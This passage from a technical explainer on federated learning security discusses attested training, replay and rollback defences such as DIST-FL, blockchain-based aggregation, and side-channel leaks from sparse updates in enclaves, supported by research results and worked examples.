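Unlike robust aggregation, this evidence remains valid no matter how many participants are malicious. But it can only detect cheating, not prevent it. Sentinel's server rejects an update before aggregation, whereas an auditor who examines ExclaveFL's graph after training may find a bad update already in the model.

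Because ExclaveFL gives up confidentiality, it does not guarantee that honest clients' updates stay hidden from whoever operates the server, and hiding them was the original reason for aggregating in an enclave. In the tests, clients added noise to their updates before sending them, and Guo and colleagues suggest combining the system with secure aggregation.

### A weaker prototype on today's hardware

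The full design needs a change to AMD's firmware. A virtual machine on a SEV-SNP processor uses secret keys in its own memory to communicate with the security processor, so a leak of that memory's contents could expose the keys. An exclave would instead use a page of memory that only it and the security processor can access. AMD's processors already have a similar page, but the security processor can write to it only while setting up the virtual machine. Guo and colleagues consider the change feasible but could not make it themselves, because the firmware is proprietary.

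The prototype uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to sign measurements. It runs in the same virtual machine as the exclave but at a higher privilege level, so the exclave cannot interfere with it. However, its signing key is now on the main processor, which also runs programs the attacker controls. These programs share hardware such as caches with the virtual TPM, so some risk of a leak remains, and the prototype lacks part of the protection that motivated the design.

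The stand-in should matter little for speed. The virtual TPM took 4 milliseconds to produce a report and AMD's security processor less than 7, while the training runs took hours. The tests used one server and four clients on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with H100 graphics chips for the two GPT-2 models. The table shows how much training throughput fell compared with ordinary virtual machines:

| Model | Protected virtual machines alone | ExclaveFL |
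|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (language) | About 4% | Under 10% |
| DistilGPT2 (language) | 1% | 6% |
| BERT (finding disease names in text) | 4% | 8% |
| MobileBERT (finding disease names in text) | 4% | 5% |
| VGG9 (images) | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet (images) | 7% | 11% |

The performance loss was below 12% for every model. For GPT-2, the whole job took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. About 60% of the extra time went into coordination and communication, because ExclaveFL runs each step in a separate virtual machine and has to move the model between them. Hashing a gigabyte of data takes about 0.7 seconds, so keeping the records adds little time. Read throughput was 62% lower on the protected disk than on an ordinary one, but most of the time went into training.

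These costs are low for organisations that already rent protected virtual machines. The tests provide little evidence about phones, which have neither this hardware nor room for several virtual machines.

Later work brings the approaches of Sentinel and ExclaveFL closer together. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a system for machine learning in protected virtual machines. It routes a program's memory writes and indirect function calls through a monitor, which ties its findings to the program's inputs and outputs in a hardware-signed report. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to large generative models that train across main processors and GPUs. It records datasets with a hash that a program can update item by item. The hash doesn't depend on the items' order, which is useful because training usually shuffles its data.

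### Which claims does the evidence support?

Systems that promise "verifiable" federated learning often verify quite different things. Rizzini and colleagues divide the evidence into seven claims, four about clients and three about the server, and count how many of their thirteen systems address each one. They also estimate how easy each claim is to implement, with 5 as the easiest:

| Claim | What the evidence has to establish | Systems out of 13 | Ease out of 5 |
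|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client's data matches an earlier commitment | 2 | 4 |
| Correct training | The update comes from running the agreed procedure on that data | 6 | 1 |
| Admissibility | The update stays within stated limits, such as a maximum size | 5 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round and no other | 1 | 5 |
| Correct admission | The server included exactly the updates that passed its checks | 2 | 4.5 |
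| Correct aggregation | The server combined those updates by the agreed rule | 10 | 2 |
| Consistency | The server showed everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

A client can often meet one claim without meeting another. Suppose the server in the earlier example accepts only updates that change the parameter by at most 0.5. Client A's 11.00 fails, but a made-up value of 1.40 passes because it changes the global value of 1.00 by only 0.40. The update is admissible although client A did no training. Similarly, a client could train correctly on data other than what it registered, and only a system that also checks data binding would detect this.

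Correct aggregation is the most common claim, partly because aggregation is a short computation that fits easily into an enclave or a cryptographic proof. Training is much harder to verify. Of the six systems that address it, Rizzini and colleagues rate SecureFL and the server-side spot checks of Li, Chen and colleagues as only partial solutions. Two others use cryptographic proofs and handle only very small models. The remaining two are Sentinel and VerifiableFL, and the survey describes Sentinel's log as a substitute for verifying the training itself.

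Uniqueness, by contrast, scores 5 for ease because a system only has to tie its evidence to the current round, yet by this count only one of the thirteen systems does so. VerifiableFL covers data, training and aggregation, but Rizzini and colleagues point out that no commodity hardware supports the full exclave design.

Checking hardware evidence also depends on the manufacturer. An auditor needs AMD's certificates to verify that a genuine AMD chip signed ExclaveFL's records. According to the survey, these certificates change over time, which complicates long-term audits.

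### Approved code, poisoned data

Suppose client A records the wrong diagnosis for 30 of its 100 patients before training begins. With Sentinel, the dataset becomes read-only with the wrong labels already in it, and the training program runs as expected. With ExclaveFL, client A commits to the poisoned dataset, uses it in every round and runs only approved programs. The logs match and the graph is complete, so both systems accept the update.

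Runtime attestation therefore has the same limit as spot checks. Sentinel's checks cover only tampering that occurs after the program has loaded the dataset, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a defence against data poisoning.

The evidence still limits a malicious client to poisoned data chosen in advance, which it cannot adjust as the global model develops. The client also cannot scale up its update or construct one directly.

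ExclaveFL can also show that a client ran an agreed cleaning program on its data. In one test, the program used a small language model to remove toxic or abusive text. It took 257 seconds per client and added about 2% to GPT-2's training time. The auditor can confirm that the training data came from this program, so a client cannot skip it unnoticed. But this evidence does not show that the filter worked, and a filter for abusive text would not recognise a wrong diagnosis.

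For sensor data, the evidence can begin earlier. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system for small devices such as smart light bulbs and factory sensors. It builds on proofs of execution, in which a device proves that it ran a particular function from start to finish and that the run produced a given output.

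Existing proofs of this kind did not suit federated learning, because they covered only functions that needed no outside input and no data from earlier runs. A client's training needs both. It starts from the server's global model and uses readings that the device may have collected over days or weeks. SLAPP adds support for the missing parts:

1. The device runs an approved function that takes a sensor reading and adds it to the local dataset. It can repeat this as often as necessary.
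2. The server sends the global model and the training settings, and the device checks that they are authentic.
3. The device trains on the dataset, which SLAPP accepts only if it came from earlier approved runs.
4. The server receives the update with a proof that covers this process, but it never sees the readings.

An attacker who takes over the device's ordinary software therefore cannot add forged readings to the dataset or replace the update without invalidating the proof. This is a stronger guarantee than Sentinel's, which covers the dataset only once training is about to start. SLAPP uses a version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, the simple processors in many cheap devices, and Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built working prototypes on a development board. They report low overhead in running time and memory. The server performs only one extra check per proof, so it can still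 apply a robust aggregation rule afterwards.

SLAPP assumes that the approved functions contain no exploitable bugs, and it excludes physical tampering with the device. Its proof also covers data only from the sensor onward. A thermometer next to a radiator can produce an authentic reading that is useless for measuring the room's temperature. Hospital records are even harder to vouch for, because the label on a scan is usually a doctor's judgement, which no sensor can confirm.

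## How are old updates and rolled-back server state kept out?

Old updates can come from slow honest clients, or from a malicious client or host that resends them. The host can also restart the aggregation enclave from an old saved state or withhold some of the enclave's messages, so that correct code repeats a round or works with an incomplete set of updates. Each case needs its own remedy.

### Late updates from honest clients

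Discarding every late update would lose useful data. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured this loss in Meta's federated learning system, training a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Training times varied by a factor of more than 100 between phones. When the server waited for all 1,000 clients in a round, the round lasted 21 times as long as the average client's training.

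The usual shortcut is to start with 30% more clients than the round needs and drop the slowest. However, the slowest phones often had the most training data, so the model became much worse for their owners. Papaya instead offers asynchronous aggregation, in which clients start and finish independently and the server uses their updates as they arrive. The table compares the three approaches after one million client updates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

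| Method | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every client | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 hours |
| Drop the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 hours |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 hours |

Papaya uses FedBuff, an algorithm that Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues designed to work with secure aggregation (*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, 2021). The server collects updates in a buffer, which can be inside an enclave, and produces a new global model each time the buffer holds $K$ updates. $K$ has to be more than one so that individual updates stay hidden.

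Each global model has a version number. If a client started from version $V_{\text{start}}$ and the server has reached version $V_{\text{now}}$ when the update arrives, the update's staleness $s$ and weight $w$ are

$$s = V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{start}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

A current update gets a weight of 1, an update with staleness 3 gets 0.5, and one with staleness 99 gets 0.1. Because the weight never reaches zero, the server also sets a maximum staleness and cuts off any client that exceeds it.

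Suppose the global value from the earlier example rose from 1.00 to 1.20 over three versions while client A was training, and A still sends its change of +0.20. Clients B and C trained from the current version and send −0.10 and +0.03. Papaya also weights updates by the number of training examples, but with equal datasets and a buffer of three, the combined change is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20 - 0.10 + 0.03}{3} = 0.01$$

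The new global value is 1.21, compared with about 1.24 if A's update had kept its full weight. Since 1.20 already suits A's data best, A's ideal update would have been zero. The weighting therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and it would reduce a useful late update by just as much.

A larger buffer also lowers staleness, because the model changes less often. Nguyen and colleagues show that if updates can be up to 100 versions old with a buffer of one, they can be at most 10 versions old with a buffer of ten. But a larger buffer slows training. Huba and colleagues found that, with 1,300 phones training at once, training took longer as the buffer grew from 100 to 1,300 updates. They recommend a buffer of 10% to 30% of the number of phones training at once. In their largest tests, asynchronous training reached the target about five times as fast as training that dropped the slowest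 clients, and used about an eighth of the communication.

### Replayed updates

Staleness weighting assumes that clients train from the model they downloaded. The server records which version it gave a client but cannot verify which version the client trained from. A malicious client could download version 40, skip the training and resend an update it had computed from version 7. The server would treat this update as fresh and give it full weight. A robust aggregation rule might also accept it, because the client originally computed it honestly.

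The host can replay updates too. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because an unaltered recording of a message still decrypts correctly as long as the enclave uses the same key. The host could deliver client A's message from round 7 again in round 12, or deliver it twice in the same round to double A's influence.

The standard defence ties each message to one round and one request, much as a nonce ties an attestation report to one request. A check along the lines that Rizzini and colleagues recommend could work as follows:

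1. At the start of round 12, the enclave gives client A a nonce, for example 9046.
2. Client A trains and sends its update together with the round number, a hash of the global model it started from, and the nonce. A single signature covers everything.
3. The enclave checks the signature and compares the other values with what it expects. It then marks the nonce as used.

If the host delivers the message from round 7, the round number, the hash and the nonce are all wrong. If it delivers the round-12 message twice, the nonce is no longer valid the second time.

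This stops the host, which cannot sign for client A, but it doesn't stop client A. Client A can attach the new nonce to its old update and sign both with its own key, producing a new message without any new training. Rizzini and colleagues treat uniqueness as a property that systems can combine with any other claim, and here it has to be combined with proof of training. The signature must come from hardware that monitored the training, as with Sentinel's signed reports, which cover the update and the nonce together.

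In VerifiableFL, tying the evidence to a round took about 0.7 seconds per client per round with GPT-2. Rizzini and colleagues could not give a figure for any other system.

Papaya's asynchronous mode has no rounds, so its enclave uses the key exchange to prevent repeats. Each client adds a random mask to its update, sends the masked update to the ordinary server, and sends the enclave only an encrypted 16-byte seed for the mask. The enclave regenerates the masks from their seeds and adds them up, and the server subtracts this total from the sum of the masked updates. The enclave therefore doesn't have to receive whole updates, which Huba and colleagues estimate would take 6.5 seconds for 1,000 clients with a 20 MB model.

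To set up the keys, the enclave prepares a numbered supply of opening messages, and the server gives each client a different one. Once the enclave has processed a reply to message 57, it ignores any further replies to it, so the server cannot count the same client twice. The enclave also releases the total of the masks only once, after a minimum number of clients have replied. If the server could get one total for 100 clients and another for 101, it could subtract them to find the last client's mask and uncover that client's update.

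### Rollbacks and withheld messages

Rules like "use each nonce once" and "release one total" work only if the enclave has a record of what it has already done. An enclave that keeps everything in memory loses both its records and its keys when it stops. In Papaya, another copy of the enclave cannot decrypt messages meant for the first because it lacks the secret numbers from the key exchange. Restarting the enclave therefore drops the clients but doesn't let the server process their messages again.

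Many services must save their state to disk so they can recover from a crash, which exposes them to rollbacks. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, point out that cloud software also restarts services often as part of normal operation, and each restart gives an attacker a chance to supply an older version of the state.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show why this is especially dangerous in federated learning. Suppose three clients with equal weights send updates of 2, 4 and 9 for one parameter, and the enclave releases the average, 5. The host then restarts the enclave from the state it had before aggregation and withholds the third client's message. This time the enclave averages 2 and 4 and releases 3. The host can now work out the missing update:

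$$3 \times 5 - 2 \times 3 = 9$$

The host never read the enclave's memory. Both averages were correct and came from attested code, and both would have passed a rule requiring at least two clients. For $k$ clients with equal weights, if $G_1$ is the average of all the updates and $G_2$ the average without client $j$, that client's update is

$$W_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

The leak requires that the host can restore the earlier state, withhold a chosen message, and read both results. Robust aggregation rules don't necessarily prevent it. Krum, for example, outputs one client's complete update. If the host repeats the run without that client, the result changes, and the host learns whose update it was.

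A host can also use these powers to bias the model. If the enclave selects clients at random, the host can keep restarting it until it gets the selection it wants. It can also accept the selection and drop messages from certain clients. Wu and colleagues note that the host doesn't need to know in advance what data each client holds, because it can observe how the model changes when different clients are missing. The host can bias the model this way even if every update in the average is honest. Requiring a minimum number of clients per round limits the damage from withheld messages but doesn't prevent it.

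### Counters and ledgers

To detect a rollback, an enclave needs a record that the host cannot revert. Some processors have a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave increases the counter whenever it saves its state and stores the new value with the state. If the counter reads 58 after a restart but the saved state contains 57, the state is out of date. Eichner and colleagues say this approach is slow and provides weak security, and the counters also wear out quickly. Google and others therefore use groups of enclaves that jointly maintain the record.

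Angel, Basu and colleagues built *Nimble*, a general service of this kind for cloud applications. Nimble maintains an append-only ledger, so applications can add entries but nobody can remove them. When an application's enclave restarts, it can use the ledger to check whether stored data is the latest version. A small program in a TEE protects the ledger, and an ordinary storage service holds the data. Several copies of the program run on different machines, and a majority must confirm each entry. Any two majorities share at least one copy, so every majority includes a copy that has confirmed the latest entry. With five copies, for example, any two groups of three overlap.

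Waiting for several machines to confirm every entry takes time. *Nimble* can confirm entries in batches, but according to *Rollbaccine* (2025), this leaves short periods in which a rollback goes unnoticed. *Rollbaccine* instead protects a virtual machine's whole disk. On file-system operations such as creating and renaming files, it was 208 times as fast as *Nimble* was without batching. Hartono and colleagues also let developers choose between a short, fixed window of vulnerability and none. Federated learning needs confirmations less often than a file system does, because an aggregation server may need only one new entry per round.

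Some rollbacks are legitimate. An operator may need to return to an earlier version after a faulty configuration or corrupted data, and a federation might want to do so after discovering a backdoor. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, which permits a rollback if an agreed policy authorises it. Rebound records each rollback in a log that reveals tampering, so applications and auditors can see that the rollback took place.

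A ledger doesn't prevent a host from withholding messages. If client C's update never reaches the enclave, the ledger records a result computed without it.

### How DIST-FL agrees on the inputs

Wu and colleagues designed DIST-FL to deal with both rollbacks and withheld messages. It uses $2f + 1$ servers, each with SGX enclaves, and tolerates up to $f$ malicious hosts that work together. These hosts may restart their enclaves, supply old state and drop messages, but Wu and colleagues assume that they cannot read or change an enclave's memory. A different server can lead each round, and a round works like this:

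1. The ledger already contains a random seed for the round. Every server's enclave uses it to derive the same list of clients, so restarting an enclave doesn't produce a different selection.
2. The selected clients train, encrypt their updates and send them to the servers.
3. The leader sends the other servers a list with one bit per client, showing which updates it has received.
4. Each server compares the list with its own updates. It sends the leader any that are missing, along with a confirmation.
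5. Once $f + 1$ servers, including the leader, have confirmed the inputs, the leader's enclave combines the updates.
6. The leader adds the encrypted result to the ledger, together with the seed for the next round. All servers then take the new global model from the ledger.

With three servers, $f$ is 1. Suppose the leader's host is malicious and drops client C's update. The leader reports 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and it needs a confirmation from one other server. Both other servers are honest, so whichever replies will also supply C's update. With five servers, the leader might have one malicious partner, but it needs three confirmations, so at least one will come from an honest server.

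The leader needs $f + 1$ confirmations so that at least one comes from an honest server. For training to continue when all $f$ malicious servers do not reply, there must be $f + 1$ honest servers, which makes $2f + 1$ in total.

The two-average attack fails because the ledger accepts only one result per round. The first result stays encrypted until the ledger has recorded it, so the host cannot read it and then restart the enclave to submit another.

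DIST-FL combines the clients' updates inside the enclave and records only the result in the ledger. This is safe because the host cannot alter the calculation there. It is also faster than recording every update before combining them. With 50 clients and a 13.1 MB model, that would require the servers to agree on 655 MB of updates per round.

Wu and colleagues also describe two shortcuts that weaken the protection. The leader can aggregate as soon as it has enough updates, without waiting for the other servers to fill the gaps, but some honest updates may be missing. The servers can also check the record only after several rounds or at the end of training, which leaves clients' privacy exposed until then.

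The guarantee that every selected honest client's update will be counted depends on timing, because the servers cannot distinguish a phone with a poor connection from one whose messages a host has dropped. Wu and colleagues assume that honest clients and servers can reach one another within seconds or minutes. This is reasonable for hospitals with stable connections, but less so for phones, which may go offline halfway through a round.

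### Testing DIST-FL

Wu and colleagues ran DIST-FL on 50 SGX cloud machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 simulated clients. They compared it with a single enclave under two attacks. In one, the host let only 20 of the usual 50 updates through in each round. In the other, it excluded clients with images of a particular class, such as trucks, and the researchers measured accuracy on that class alone. They used CIFAR-10 and another image dataset, FEMNIST:

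| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy with one enclave | Accuracy with DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| Fewer clients | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Excluded class | CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Excluded class | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

With ten classes, 12.5% is only slightly better than guessing. When the host tried to reduce the number of clients, DIST-FL reached the same accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for training without an attack.

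The second attack was a severe test because the host knew which clients had images of the excluded class. A host that had to find this out by trial and error would probably do less damage. The results also depend on DIST-FL's assumptions, since the tests did not include honest clients with unreliable connections or more than $f$ malicious hosts.

The extra protection roughly doubled the training time. Wu and colleagues compared DIST-FL with a single enclave and two more expensive designs. One put all the individual updates through the agreement process, and the other used multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which three servers compute on hidden values without enclaves:

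| Design | Time | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|
| Single enclave | about 1,210 s | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | about 2,350 s | 84% |
| Agreement on every update | 2,480 s | 33% |
| Multi-party computation | 2,097 s | 39% |

The researchers stopped the last two runs early because they were so slow. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL for a 0.9 MB model, but it took about four times as long per round in the larger tests. It also avoids rollbacks and other weaknesses of TEEs because it doesn't depend on enclaves.

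Most of DIST-FL's extra time went into coordination between servers. Increasing the number of servers from four to eight made no noticeable difference, and neither did non-IID data. The more updates the leader was missing, the longer it took to retrieve them. Even when the leader started with none of the 50 updates, DIST-FL was about four times as fast as the design that required agreement on every update.

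DIST-FL also handled crashes well. In a test with nine servers, training was almost unaffected when four servers other than the leader failed. When the leader failed, training paused for about a second while another server took over. Training stopped when eight servers failed at once, as expected for a design that tolerates four failures. Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that training will always continue, because they assume server operators have little reason to obstruct it.

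The design excludes side channels, for which Wu and colleagues rely on existing protections in modern processors and software. Against malicious clients, Wu and colleagues rely on existing robust aggregation rules inside the enclave. They say these rules can readily neutralise such clients, but the tests of robust rules on non-IID data do not support that much confidence. DIST-FL ensures that a selected client's update reaches the rule, whether the update is honest or poisoned.

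Among earlier systems, Wu and colleagues consider Papaya vulnerable to both biased selection and repeated aggregation because, they say, it assumes a server that is curious but follows the protocol. They may overstate the risk of repeated aggregation, since Papaya's security proof allows for a malicious server and another copy of its enclave cannot reuse the old messages. Papaya's server can still leave clients out, however. They also rate DeTA, which splits updates among several enclaves, as vulnerable to both attacks. In their view, Google's ledger prevents repeated aggregation but not biased selection.

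### Recording results on a blockchain

Two other systems keep a shared record on a blockchain. *Voltran* aggregates updates in SGX enclaves outside the blockchain and stores the encrypted global model on it. A committee of enclave operators assigns clients to enclaves and tells each enclave the current round number. The enclave rejects any update whose round number doesn't match. After aggregation, it signs the encrypted model together with the round number, and a smart contract checks both before storing the result. A host therefore cannot pass off the model from round 7 as the result of round 12.

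*Voltran* gives less protection against a host that withholds messages. Its threat model allows the host to delay or reject messages, but the design has no equivalent of DIST-FL's confirmations. The committee monitors whether each enclave operator is online and replaces any that fail, but this doesn't help if an operator stays online and drops only client C's updates. *Voltran* also assumes that the committee and the blockchain are secure.

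In *Voltran*, the enclave encrypts each global model with a key that the clients share, so a host acting alone would see only ciphertext. This makes it harder for the host to compare repeated averages. But the clients need to read the model, so a malicious client could decrypt the results for the host.

*Voltran* can divide a large model among several enclaves, each of which combines one part of every client's update. With 500 clients and ResNet-18, a full round took 280 seconds, compared with 1,033 seconds for SEAR, which uses one enclave. With 100 clients and BERT, a much larger language model, protection increased aggregation time from 1.9 to 8.6 seconds, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

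In *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kalapaaking, Khalil and colleagues (2023) have every blockchain node repeat the aggregation. In their example, warehouses use cameras to sort boxes of clothing, and each warehouse trains a model on its own server and sends it to all the nodes. Every node combines the models in its own SGX enclave, which signs the result. The nodes then compare hashes of their results and add the model that the majority computed to the blockchain.

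A node that uses an old model or omits a warehouse gets a different hash, and the others outvote it. This protects the official model as long as most nodes receive the same updates. But if warehouse C's update reaches only half of the honest nodes before they aggregate, they compute two different averages, and neither may have a majority. DIST-FL avoids this by settling the inputs first and calculating the average once.

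The majority vote also does not protect the warehouses' privacy from an individual node. In the published algorithm, the enclave returns the global model to its node before the vote. A malicious node could therefore run its enclave twice with different inputs and compare the results, even if the other nodes later rejected both. Kalapaaking and colleagues also say that the node, rather than the warehouse, encrypts each model for the enclave, which suggests that the node can read the model beforehand.

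The system's overhead was small. Combining 40 copies of VGG16, a large image model, took 21.8 seconds with SGX and 19.1 seconds without it. With 20 nodes, checking the global model took about 180 milliseconds and adding it to the blockchain took about 230. Accuracy was 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points lower with SGX, although an enclave should compute the same average as an ordinary processor. *Voltran*, which also uses SGX, changed accuracy by less than one point, so this system's implementation probably caused the loss.

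The main differences between the three designs are these:

| | *Voltran* | Kalapaaking and colleagues | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where aggregation runs | One enclave, or several that each handle part of the model | Every node's enclave | The leader's enclave |
| What the shared record contains | The encrypted model, signed with its round number | The model that most nodes computed | The encrypted model and the next random seed |
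| Who determines which updates count | The host can delay or reject updates | Each node separately | At least $f + 1$ servers together |

Clients can also check whether the server used their updates. Rizzini and colleagues describe systems that publish a hash of every update in the average, so that a client can look for its own. This lets clients detect dropped updates without needing several servers to confirm the inputs. But the client finds out only after the model has changed, and a phone that has gone offline may never check.

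## What can the host learn by watching an enclave's memory and timing?

A host that cannot read an enclave's memory may still be able to work out which parts of memory the program touches, how long each step takes and how much data it sends. These indirect leaks are called side channels. DIST-FL and several other designs leave them to separate protections. How much they reveal about a client depends largely on whether the client sends a full update or only part of one.

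### Pages, cache lines and running time

The host still manages the machine's memory, including the parts it cannot read. It allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 KB, and can make a page temporarily unavailable. If the enclave then needs that page, the processor raises a page fault, and the host has to supply the page. The host learns from the fault which page the enclave needed, but not what is on it.

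The host can learn more detail from the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps recently used data in 64-byte lines. The enclave shares the cache with other programs, and cached data loads faster than data in main memory, so a host that measures loading times can infer which lines the enclave has used.

Running time can also reveal secrets. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that publishes the same average for two datasets but takes much longer to process one of them. Anyone who can time the service can tell which dataset it used.

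AMD's SEV-SNP has a further leak because the host can read the encrypted contents of memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the host can see whether a block of 16 bytes has changed. Intel TDX prevents the host from reading this ciphertext. The table shows how precisely each signal could locate a parameter that takes up 4 bytes:

| What the host observes | Smallest area | Parameters in that area | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
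|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page use | 4 KB | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |
| Cache use | 64 bytes | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in ciphertext | 16 bytes | 4 | Yes, though AMD plans a fix for its Zen 5 processors | No |

AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude page and cache leaks from the threat models of their protected virtual machines, so whoever writes the aggregation program has to prevent those leaks.

### Why sparse updates leak and full ones do not

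Suppose a model has eight parameters and the enclave keeps a running total for each. Client A sends a change for all eight. The enclave adds these changes to totals 1 through 8 in order, then does the same for client B. The order doesn't depend on the values, so the host learns only the number of clients and the size of the model. *OLIVE*, which Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa published at the VLDB database conference in 2023, includes a proof that this kind of sum leaks nothing through its memory accesses.

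Many systems save bandwidth by sending only part of each update, which is called sparsification. In the standard method, top-k, a client sends its $k$ largest changes, each with its position in the model. This can reduce communication by a factor of 10 to 1,000 or more. Suppose client A sends changes of +0.30 for parameter 2 and −0.10 for parameter 7. The enclave now accesses only totals 2 and 7, not the other six. A host that can follow these accesses learns which parameters client A changed, though not by how much.

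Eight real parameters would fit in a single cache line, so the host could not tell them apart this way. But a model with a million parameters takes up 62,500 lines, and the pattern of lines that a client's update touches can be distinctive.

Compressing the values or sending the positions in a different format does not help, because the enclave still has to add each value in the right place. Choosing $k$ positions at random would remove the risk, since they would be unrelated to the client's data. However, random selection produces worse models than top-k, particularly when clients send less than 1% of their parameters.

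Masking is hard to combine with top-k updates because masks cancel only if clients send the same positions, and clients' top-k lists hardly overlap, especially when the data is non-IID. Newer cryptographic schemes try to avoid this problem without enclaves. In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Tang and Zhu (2026) combine random masks with permutations, which rearrange the positions. They report accuracy comparable to full updates when clients send only 1% of their parameters. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) hides both the values and the positions using secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

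### What the positions reveal about a client's data

The positions are sensitive because they depend on the client's training data. A client that trains only on images of cats and trucks tends to change different parameters from one that trains on images of ships. In a medical federation, the label on an image may be a patient's diagnosis.

Kato and colleagues tested whether a server could infer the labels in a client's data from the positions alone. They assumed a server that is curious but follows the protocol, with access to three things:

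- the memory access pattern of the aggregation enclave
- the global model from each round
- a labelled test dataset that covers the same classes as the clients' data

The last two are easy to justify, because a server normally needs both to check how well the model works. An outsider could also get the models by joining as a client.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and gave each client images from two of the classes. When clients sent the top 1.25% of their parameters, the server inferred the labels with about 90% accuracy or better. A label picked at random would match one of the client's two classes 2% of the time. Stronger compression saved more bandwidth but also revealed more about the data. The attack almost always succeeded when clients sent the top 0.3% of their parameters, and rarely did when they sent the top 10%.

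In a test on CIFAR-10, knowing only which cache lines the enclave used was nearly as informative as knowing the exact positions. The server also needed little test data, since 100 labelled images of handwritten digits worked almost as well as the full set of 10,000.

The more classes a client had, the harder it was for the attack to infer the complete list, although the server's best single guess was still usually right. The models were also small, with about 45,000 to 202,000 parameters. The results are therefore strong evidence of a risk for clients with specialised data, but weaker evidence for large models or for clients whose data covers most classes.

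Adding differential privacy noise to the combined update would not prevent this attack, because the enclave adds the noise only after the host has observed the memory accesses.

### What makes an algorithm oblivious

An oblivious algorithm is one whose sequence of memory accesses does not depend on the secret data. *OLIVE* uses a standard formal definition. An algorithm $M$ is oblivious up to $\delta$ if, for any two inputs $I$ and $I'$ of equal length,

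$$\text{Accesses}^{M}(\lambda, I) \;\overset{\delta(\lambda)}{\equiv}\; \text{Accesses}^{M}(\lambda, I')$$

Here $\text{Accesses}^M$ is the ordered list of memory accesses that the algorithm makes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection, much like the length of an encryption key. The list may be partly random, so the formula compares probability distributions. The symbol in the middle means that the probability of any event differs by at most $\delta$ between the two distributions.

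If $\delta$ is negligibly small, the algorithm is fully oblivious: an observer who sees every access cannot tell which input the program had. If $\delta$ is 1, the accesses can identify the input with certainty. The plain sum has a $\delta$ of 0 for full updates but 1 for sparse updates, because two lists of different positions always produce different accesses.

The definition compares only inputs of equal length, so an oblivious algorithm may still reveal how much data it received. If one client sent 50 changes and another sent 5,000, the host could see the difference. With top-k, every client sends the same number of changes.

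Oblivious RAM (ORAM) can hide the memory accesses of any program. It makes extra reads and writes and regularly shuffles the stored data, so an observer can count the operations but not see which data they involve (*TENNOR*, 2026).

Early work of this kind focused on the encrypted memory outside the TEE, but a TEE's own memory accesses and its use of shared hardware can leak too. PathORAM, the most efficient general method according to *OLIVE*, assumes a small private memory where nobody can observe accesses. In an SGX enclave, only the processor's registers, which hold the few values it is working on, are private in this sense. Earlier researchers adapted PathORAM to this limit, but their version is slow.

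### Adding sparse updates with fixed memory accesses

Kato and colleagues designed two oblivious algorithms specifically for aggregation. For every change it receives, the simpler one goes through all the totals and writes each back to memory, altered if the position matches and unchanged if it doesn't. The program chooses between the two values with a conditional move, a processor instruction that selects a value inside the registers. An ordinary "if" statement could make the program run different code in the two cases, which the host might notice.

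This method is safe, but if 100 clients each send 10,000 changes to a model with a million parameters, the enclave has to make a trillion visits. Visiting one total in each cache line hides the position from a host that can only distinguish lines, but still takes 62.5 billion visits.

The faster algorithm sorts the changes instead. Suppose client A sends +0.30 for parameter 2 and −0.10 for parameter 7, while client B sends +0.10 for parameter 2 and +0.40 for parameter 5. The enclave then works as follows:

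1. It puts the four changes in a list and adds a zero for each of the eight parameters, which makes twelve entries.
2. It sorts the list by position.
3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbouring entries with the same position. It keeps the sum in the last of these entries and turns the others into dummies.
4. It sorts the list again, which moves the dummies to the end.
5. It reads the first eight entries, which are the combined changes for the whole model.

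In the example, the list develops like this, with a dash for each dummy:

| After step | Contents of the list (position: value) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1: 0, 2: 0, 2: +0.30, 2: +0.10, 3: 0, 4: 0, 5: 0, 5: +0.40, 6: 0, 7: 0, 7: −0.10, 8: 0 |
| 3 | 1: 0, –, –, 2: +0.40, 3: 0, 4: 0, –, 5: +0.40, 6: 0, –, 7: −0.10, 8: 0 |
| 4 | 1: 0, 2: +0.40, 3: 0, 4: 0, 5: +0.40, 6: 0, 7: −0.10, 8: 0, –, –, –, – |

The zeros ensure that every position occurs at least once, so the number of dummies always equals the number of changes the clients sent, however much their positions overlap.

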